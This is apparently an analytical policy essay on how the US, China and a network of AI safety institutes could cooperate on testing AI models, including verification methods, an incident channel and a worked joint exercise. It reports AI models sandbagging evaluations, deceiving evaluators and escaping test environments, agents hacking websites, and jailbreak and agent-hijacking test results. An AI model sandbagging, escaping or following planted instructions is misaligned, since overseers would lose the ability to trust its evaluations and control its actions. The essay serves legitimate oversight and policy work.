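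The main drawback of testing only open-weight models is that the most capable models are closed, so the tests would provide no direct evidence about the newest American systems. The tests would also usually take place after the developer had published the weights. China could object that the arrangement was one-sided, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Including American and European open-weight models would partly answer that complaint.

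Even with open-weight models, shared testing can reveal the institutes' own methods. If they used only published prompts and tools, they would reveal little but might underestimate what a model could do. They could compare results from these basic tests and keep any more demanding tests private.

### Testing at home and exchanging scores

Two governments could also agree on a test, run it separately on their own models, and exchange only the scores. This would work for closed and even unreleased models, because no model, private task or transcript would leave either country.

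Each side could no longer check whether the other's scores were true. It would have to trust that the other institute had tested the model it named, tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, and reported the result honestly. Governments might have reasons to understate a model's hacking score, to help its developer avoid restrictions, or to overstate it, to impress a rival.

A score can mislead even when an institute reports it honestly. The institute might have used weak prompts, or the model might have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that tests need to remain reliable even when developers or models do this, and that the science of evaluation still needs much more work. Sharing full logs would help, but it would bring back the risk of leaks that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

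Unverified scores could still have some value, because they would give other governments something to ask about where they now have nothing. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But unverified scores would be a poor basis for an important decision, such as relaxing a safeguard because the other side reported that its models were harmless.

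Rivals can make scores more credible by testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal tests on the other's public models, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recounts. In September 2026, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so again, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Each would get access to the other's commercial models over the internet and promise not to keep data from the tests.

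The tester then produces the score itself and can keep its private tasks out of the developer's published results, but it must still send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. A promise to delete data works better between two American companies, which can sue each other, than between rival governments. The exchange would be uneven at first, because American institutes already test Chinese models while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their products in China. A Chinese institute would probably need special permission, with a limit on the number of questions it could ask.

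### Using a neutral host

A neutral host could run the tests for both sides. It would receive the model from one country and the private tasks from the other, and report only the results. Neither side would see the other's secrets, and the host could confirm that it had run the agreed test.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a precedent for protecting secrets during inspections. Its standard inspection agreement requires it to protect "commercial and industrial secrets", and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But an inspector can often measure nuclear material without learning how to build a weapon. A host that received the weights of an unreleased model would hold the developer's most valuable product in a form a thief could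 copy, and both governments would have to trust the host's staff and computers.

Special hardware could reduce the need for that trust. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner while the chip processes it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes loading the model, the test program and the questions into such an area, running the test there, and publishing the result with a cryptographic proof of what ran. This would hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that others have already built a prototype of a mutually private test with existing technology.

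This is harder for the largest models, which run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted output from only one chip might not tell an auditor enough. China might also have to trust chips designed in the United States, or vice versa. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines more than 20 ways for countries to check each other's AI work, including some that protect confidential information, but it also lists unsolved research problems.

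Research on these methods belongs to verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider most suitable for cooperation between rivals. The two countries could therefore work on the tools for a private test before they trusted each other enough to use them. Each would have to guard against the other building a backdoor into the tools to fake the results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

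Sealing a test, even perfectly, would make mistakes harder to find. In the network's pilot exercise, for example, a sealed test would have certified Singapore's low first score on the maths problems as the true output of the agreed program, and nobody outside would have seen that the program was reading the answers wrongly. The two sides could reduce this risk by first running the whole test on an open-weight model, where both can read everything, and sealing it only once their scores agree.

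## Talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI risk

The United States and China have begun to talk directly with each other, outside the network, about testing AI models. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risk and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Several other promises come only from American officials.

| Commitment | Who announced it | Known state |
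|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments | Officials met in September and set the next round for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Not working in mid-November |
| Exchange of testing practices | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No known exchange |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent | No published rules |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | President Trump | No published content |

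### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

In November 2023, at the San Francisco summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for consultations on AI. In Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), published before the network existed, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment ruled out helping Beijing to "red-team their censorship systems", but thought the two sides could work together on standard tests for powerful models before deployment.

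US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the meeting focused on military uses of AI, and unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University had prepared the ground for it since 2019. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recounts. Sheehan had suggested such a commitment nine months earlier because neither side would have to give up much. There is no sign that the Geneva meeting or the nuclear commitment led to work on testing.

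### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The White House's own fact sheet began with the wider US-China relationship and Xi's planned visit to Washington.

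The two governments then said little more about the dialogue. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that few details were public. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* later described the dialogue as an idea the leaders had discussed in May but not formalised, a weaker claim than Guo's. The talks planned for September would be the first on AI under Trump, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

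Some former American officials thought the talks were worthwhile even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, and that it would also help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read such remarks, which give them a good reason to reveal little.

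### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent had told Axios beforehand that he expected the discussions to cover both open and closed models. Most of the leading closed models are American, so that scope would include US models. Trade and rare earths were also on the agenda.

After the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Four days later, a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm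 that China had agreed to a hotline, as Bessent was by then saying (Beijing Daily, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线*, 2026).

Both governments confirmed the agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical. The White House said the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council said they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Both said they had agreed to establish an incident channel. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

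The two sides differed over what to call the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is minor, but it is a reason to be cautious about later agreements that only the American side has described.

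On 28 September, a journalist asked Guo whether China was changing its position, since such a narrow mechanism seemed closer to American thinking than to China's. Guo repeated China's preference for the United Nations and said China was also willing to keep talking through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China evidently regards the bilateral talks as an addition to its UN policy.

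### Bessent's statement on testing

In October, unnamed sources said the two governments were preparing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported.

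Bessent was reading prepared remarks, so he probably chose the word "expect" deliberately. No Chinese official is known to have made a matching statement. The two governments could fulfil Bessent's promise by swapping guidance and benchmarks that are already public, but neither would learn much.

A few days later, Reuters cited several people familiar with the discussions as saying that the incident channel was not yet operational (republished in Daily Sabah as *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*). The sources did not explain the delay. Until then, the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

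### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. He did not describe a new agreement.

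The American accounts went further. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, the agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

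Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump gave no details of their content or timing. His tone had still changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead. China's embassy in Washington responded by repeating the general sentence Xi had used in Shenzhen, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. The two governments' accounts agree on the principle of human control, but only the American accounts mention specific commitments.

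Neither Trump nor Bessent is known to have said after the meeting that the channel was working or that the two sides had exchanged anything on testing. UDN reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place, and no results are known. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

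### Who would exchange testing methods

Neither government has named the agencies that would exchange testing practices. Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, are economic officials, and their teams prepared the November round within the framework for trade talks. The two teams would need technical staff from elsewhere.

On the American side, CAISI is the obvious choice to discuss general testing methods, since it drafted the government's public guide to testing. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, while the Treasury leads on China. The security agencies working on classified tests of AI models' hacking skills are unlikely to explain their methods to China.

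Several Chinese agencies could represent China in the talks, and none is the clear favourite. The Cyberspace Administration has the legal powers, the industry ministry has CAICT's testers, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has publicly backed CnAISDA. China could send a mixed delegation, but American testers would then need to find out which members had run the tests under discussion.

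Attaching the AI dialogue to trade talks gives it powerful sponsors but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that unrelated disputes have derailed some earlier talks and that other talks turned into exchanges of grievances.

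The network's other nine members do not take part in the dialogue. If American testers learned something useful from it about Chinese methods, Britain or Japan would benefit only if the US government shared it.

### What a working channel needs

If AI agents built by an American company escaped from a test and got into the computers of a Chinese port, the port's engineers would see what looked like an attack from the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. The incident channel is meant to give them a way to do so.

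The two governments first need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Bessent's original proposal was limited to threats to national security, but the September texts refer simply to "incidents". The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If the definition is too broad, officials will receive so many alerts that they stop reading them carefully. If it is too narrow or vague, they may spend the first hours of an incident arguing about whether to send an alert.

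AI models escaping from test environments would be a sensible first topic for the talks. American companies have admitted to such escapes. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists them as a risk, along with models that deceive their evaluators, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express).

In October, security researchers reported that a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways. It attributed the activity to tests of other companies' models and found no deliberate targeting, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A definition based on damage would probably exclude this case. A definition based on unauthorised access to foreign systems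 would cover it only if the agents had entered a system without permission, but would immediately cover the break-in at the port.

The channel also needs named offices with staff on duty at all hours. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it. Contact between senior officials is a poor substitute, because they may be asleep, out of office or under orders not to talk. A channel that depended on personal contacts could fail when an official is replaced, as Trump's national cyber director was in November.

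Even a staffed hotline is useless if nobody answers. Kimmel notes that an American call on a defence hotline went unanswered in 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis. Regular test messages about minor incidents would be one way to do that, and would also show which office replies and how quickly.

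Finally, both sides need rules for what follows an alert. In the port example, the American office would have to say which system was involved, when the escape began and whether the company could shut the agents down. The Chinese office would confirm receipt and report what the agents were doing. The two governments would also have to settle some harder questions:

- Does an alert count as an admission of responsibility?
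- How soon must the other side reply?
- May it pass the details on to companies that need to protect themselves?
- May it use them for any other purpose?

The question about companies is especially important because a private operator may be the only one able to disconnect the affected computers. The Straits Times reported in September that one reason to doubt the alert system would work well was that private companies were not involved.

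### Neither government gets the information it would have to send

The channel's main weakness may be that the two governments lack the information it would need. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, who researches AI policy, argue in their Project Syndicate essay *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently give their own governments this information.

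No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin write that some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a commitment to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require anyone to inform regulators. A separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report hacks and other incidents. It is not a regulator, so its recommendations would not be binding without other measures.

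The Chinese government has more power over companies but divides it among several agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical expertise, according to Lee and Hedlin, while many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC have visited laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. These visits suggest that the government wants to know more about models before they are released, though they cannot replace regular reporting.

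China's rules on generative AI also apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Zhao says regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to watch a model's development. The government might therefore learn that an unreleased model had escaped during training only if the developer chose to report it or officials knew to ask.

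The objection is convincing about what the law requires, but a channel could still help without new laws. Governments can learn of an incident from its victims, their own intelligence agencies or a company that comes forward, as OpenAI did after its agents hacked several websites. Once officials know what to ask, they can usually get answers from a company in their own country. The delay in finding out would matter most in a case like the port, where a duty to report within a few hours might settle the matter before either government had to guess the other's intentions.

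Lee and Hedlin recommend that the United States make its testing policy public and binding, and set rules for independent audits. An industry association or a government agency, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the auditors. In China, they want the Cyberspace Administration to define what companies must report, and technical bodies to develop and validate the tests. These reforms would also give the two governments more to discuss, since each would know more about how its developers test their models.

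A channel for reporting AI incidents would not make either government willing to send bad news. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to withhold information, as it did with COVID-19, according to the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". American officials also have reason to hesitate, because a warning about an escaped model would reveal to China what that model can do. Each government is most likely to use the channel when the other has already noticed the incident and staying silent would look like an admission of guilt.

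## Ways to work with Chinese institutions on testing

Governments that want better tests of Chinese models have several options, from giving China a full seat in the network to testing the models without Chinese involvement. The options differ most in whose consent they need. A seat probably requires all ten members to agree, while any institute can download a published Chinese model and test it.

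### Full membership

China would need a national body to represent it in the network. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that in 2024, people working on international AI policy told China it would have to create its own institute to be considered for an invitation to the network's first meeting. Chinese agencies then argued over who would control the new body, CnAISDA, which did not appear until three months after the meeting. Sheehan was told that it comes under the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, although it is not formally part of the government.

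There is no sign that an invitation followed. Kenya and Australia had become founding members without saying clearly whether they would set up institutes, so the condition apparently did not apply to everyone. The condition may never have been official, since Sheehan does not say who passed it on. Still, Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that meeting an informal condition would get them into the network, so the members would need to put any new offer in writing.

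The United States would probably be the hardest member to persuade. NIST lists helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence) among the American institute's tasks. It would be awkward for an institute with that task to give China an equal say in common testing practices.

In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led global organisation that included China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested forming it by linking the American institute with those of other countries. It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept Chinese participation, and nothing is known to have come of the idea.

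Full membership would give China the most influence of any option. It would also be hard to undo, because the current members have published no procedure for removing a member.

### Associate or observer status

A lesser status, such as the associate or observer tier in the IAPS scheme, would let China contribute without a vote. IAPS named possible Chinese observers, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, as well as CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The members would first have to agree to create such a status. An observer could, for example, comment on drafts of the next testing guide without seeing any member's domestic test results.

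Britain invited Chinese officials to some of the meetings at Bletchley Park, and Chinese experts attended some sessions in San Francisco. These are partial precedents, but neither led to joint testing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that including senior Chinese figures in the Bletchley Park summit, and in a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, helped make safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. This is some of the better evidence that contact strengthens Chinese safety experts, but it is a judgement by outside researchers, and Chinese concern was already growing before the summit.

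Partial status could also cause offence. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them to Bletchley Park at the last minute, whereas France invited them to the Paris summit early and at leader level. China sent a vice minister to Bletchley Park and a vice premier to Paris. Sheehan thinks the Paris summit's different emphasis may also explain the more senior delegation. Even so, Beijing would probably receive an early invitation to named scientists better than a late offer of partial membership.

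### A place in one joint exercise

China could also join for a single test, as in the temporary projects IAPS proposed for newcomers. The experience would help members decide whom to include next time.

No government outside the network is known to have taken part in one of its testing exercises. But an exercise can go ahead without every member, as the second and third did without the United States. The American government might therefore only have to not object to a Chinese guest, which is easier than voting for Chinese membership.

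Because all the teams would see each other's logs and methods, the choice of model and tasks matters a great deal.

### A link between one institute and a Chinese body

Two institutes can cooperate directly if their governments allow it. Singapore, a member of the network, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming, for example, though it is not clear what the work produced.

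There is no public record of an agreement, joint test or staff exchange between UK AISI and a Chinese body. The known connections are looser. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses UK AISI's Inspect software, which is publicly available. Members of a British delegation attended CnAISDA's evening on evaluation in July 2026, but the organisers did not say in their account whether any came from UK AISI. When UK AISI tested Kimi K3 that month, it worked with the American institute, and there is no sign that the developer, Moonshot, took part.

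Singer argued in 2024 that Britain already had the expertise to judge which technical exchanges might improve Chinese AI, and should not let the complexity of the task deter it. Singer may well be right about the expertise, but UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if it entered a formal Chinese partnership. Singapore or another member with less to lose could try such a partnership more easily.

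A direct link between American and Chinese government testers faces a different obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single structure that combines skill in testing models, authority over national security and the ability to coordinate diplomacy. Sheehan finds that powerful people on the Chinese side often lack experience abroad, and that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power.

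Experts recommend different Chinese partners partly because the institutions have different powers. For talks on mandatory testing, Sheehan favours the Cyberspace Administration, which writes and enforces the rules, though he would have it lead a working group rather than the whole delegation. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommends CAICT for work on evaluations. CAICT can compare test methods with a foreign institute, but only a regulator can make a Chinese company change its practices.

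A link between one member institute and a Chinese institution would be quicker to set up than an arrangement involving ten governments. But the other members would learn only what that member chose to tell them, and might wonder what it had given the Chinese institution in return.

### Working through Singapore, the UN or a standards body

A third party can bring Chinese and Western experts together without anyone having to settle China's status in the network. Singapore did this in April 2025 by hosting a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and other experts from 11 countries, including China and the United States. They wrote the Singapore Consensus, which sorts research priorities into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them once they are in use.

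The participants came as experts, so no government had to sign anything. That made agreement easier but limited its effect. The consensus is a research agenda and does not commit any institute to run tests or share results. It is a good precedent for writing guidance with Chinese experts, but a weak one for exchanging data with them.

Singapore is well placed to host more of this work because it has ties to both the United States and China. It belongs to the network and signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. Its national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Singapore therefore has a practical reason to want reliable tests of Chinese models, and commercial and diplomatic reasons not to anger either country.

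The UN's scientific panel on AI would suit China's preference for working through the UN. The panel reports on what scientists know about AI's effects, so it could summarise test results but not produce them. While the UN was still planning the panel, IAPS suggested connecting it with the network. The network would supply technical expertise and the UN would supply legitimacy. Network members could send the panel their published results without a new agreement, but anything more formal would conflict with Trump's rejection of global control over AI.

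Standards bodies already have both Chinese and American members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, could turn parts of the network's guidance into a formal standard that companies in both countries could adopt. This would take years, but testing methods change within months. The United States also aims to dominate AI standards, so the two countries would be competing in such a body as well as cooperating.

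WAICO would be a poor choice of neutral host. It is based in Shanghai, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that observers see it as a rival to American-led efforts.

### Unofficial dialogue

Scientists and companies can meet without committing their governments to anything. In July and October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere held confidential talks in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions, according to a Financial Times report cited by DailyAI. The talks did not include ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, large Chinese companies whose practices the participants might have hoped to change.

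The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. The first three meetings, all held by late 2024, led to joint statements that expressed serious concern about AI risks and called for international cooperation. The third, in Venice in September 2024, produced three proposals, which Singer recommended to the British government:

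- **Emergency preparedness:** governments would agree how to convene their AI safety authorities and adopt a minimum set of precautions.
- **Safety assurance:** developers would have to stop work on models that reached certain levels of risk.
- **Verification research:** governments would fund independent work on ways to check developers' safety tests.

Singer thought these proposals were practical and unlikely to give China new military abilities or reveal Western ones. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 resembles the first proposal, but there is no evidence that the scientists' statement led to it. Unofficial talks can prepare the way for official ones, as those between Brookings and Tsinghua did for the Geneva meeting of 2024, though this may take a long time. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial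 US-China dialogue to argue for continued contact despite the rivalry.

The latest known example is an October 2026 visit by Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account. The delegation briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

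According to Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia AI can give an informed opinion on both questions but cannot answer the first for the Chinese government. Maxwell mentions no agreement to test models or exchange methods.

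Dialogue takes few resources and can continue when official relations are bad. Its main risk is probably wasted effort, though careless participants can also reveal what a company is working on.

### Testing Chinese models without China

The loosest option is to test Chinese models whose developers have published the weights, which requires no one's permission. The American institute has done the most public testing of this kind, with five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

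NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reports large differences in safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

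The strongest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models and so has an interest in the matter. He called the evaluation a political attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that the institute had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check. He also complained that it had looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer.

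Some of this criticism is fair. The institute did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one model can't show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses are typical of open models. Private benchmarks are hard for outsiders to check, though they keep developers from training on the questions. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", which gave critics good reason to suspect a political purpose. But these problems don't make the figures wrong, and Hartford himself accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, which he attributed to lower spending on safety training.

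The institute's next DeepSeek evaluation dealt with some of these problems. For its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to make sure it was running the model properly. Scores from CAISI (2026) show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
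| Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 44% | 78% |
| Fixing real software faults | 74% | 81% |
| Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |

A developer that reported only the last three rows could truthfully say that its model was close to the frontier. To combine such results, the institute used a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

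p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The institute put the models' abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, the 460-point gap would give GPT-5.5 odds of about 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a simplification because DeepSeek's model was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind it in hacking.

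Comparing safeguards is harder. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026, it ran the model on its own servers but reached the American models through their providers' online services, with the companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is reasonable for a criminal who downloads the model and so would face no such filters, but less so for an ordinary Z.ai customer.

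GLM-5.2 also shows that Chinese models are not all alike. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on a web browser, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

Outsiders still depend on what a developer chooses to publish. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. If Z.ai had not published the prompt, CAISI would have underrated the model.

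Testing without China also lets the tester's own government decide when to release the results and how to use them. A Just Security contributor who led AI diplomacy at the State Department saw the US institute test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The article proposes that close partners in the network regularly test Chinese models together, perhaps with India, Israel and Taiwan. It argues that shared evidence would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on those models as protectionism. That may be true, but Chinese institutes probably wouldn't want to join a network whose tests were used to justify banning their country's products.

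This approach relies on Chinese companies continuing to publish model weights. Stanford HAI saw no immediate sign of a change in late 2025, but warned that a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also thinks that a major security incident is the one thing that could change China's policy. Outside testers could then lose access when they most needed it.

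### A worked case: China as a guest in one exercise

The members could invite a Chinese team to a single exercise on an open-weight model. This would let them find out whether the team can produce results they can use, without giving the team anything valuable.

Singapore would be a good host to invite the Chinese team, since it has helped lead all three earlier exercises. Britain, as coordinator, would tell the other members several months ahead and ask for objections. The United States would not have to take part. If it objects, Singapore could still run the same test with the Chinese team outside the network.

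Singapore addresses the invitation to CnAISDA to give it official standing. It asks for the Shanghai AI Laboratory to do the testing for China, so that all the teams can run the same Inspect code. BAAI does not take part because it is on the US Entity List, which could create legal problems for some participants. Before work begins, CnAISDA obtains written confirmation from the NDRC that the laboratory may publish its results, whatever they are.

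Singapore and a second network member, perhaps Australia, would run the same test as the Shanghai team. The teams would measure how often hidden instructions in emails and web pages can hijack an AI agent. This concerns both sides, since China's latest safety framework also covers malicious instructions to agents. The teams would use a model from the French company Mistral, so that neither an American nor a Chinese product is being tested. They would run 400 public tasks in English and Mandarin, using only attack texts that are already online.

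The guest laboratory gets the tasks, the grading rules and the other teams' full logs for this model. It does not get private test questions, attacks that an institute has designed itself, results from other tests or an account on anyone else's computers.

All three teams must publish their results on the same day and under their own names. They must include their first and corrected scores, settings, margins of error, logs and any remaining disagreements. They must also agree in advance on a short joint announcement that describes the Chinese team as a guest and avoids words like "adversary".

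**What would count as success.** The corrected scores should differ by no more than chance would explain. If about 20% of the attacks work, the standard error of the difference between two teams is roughly

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A remaining gap of more than about 6 points would therefore need an explanation. (The teams use the same tasks, so the true margin is probably smaller.) A large gap between the first scores would not be a failure if the teams could trace its cause, as they did in the network's pilot. The exercise should also teach the members something they could not get from Chinese publications. Native Mandarin speakers in Shanghai might, for instance, catch errors by the judge model, which disagreed with human graders on more than a tenth of the Mandarin answers in the second exercise.

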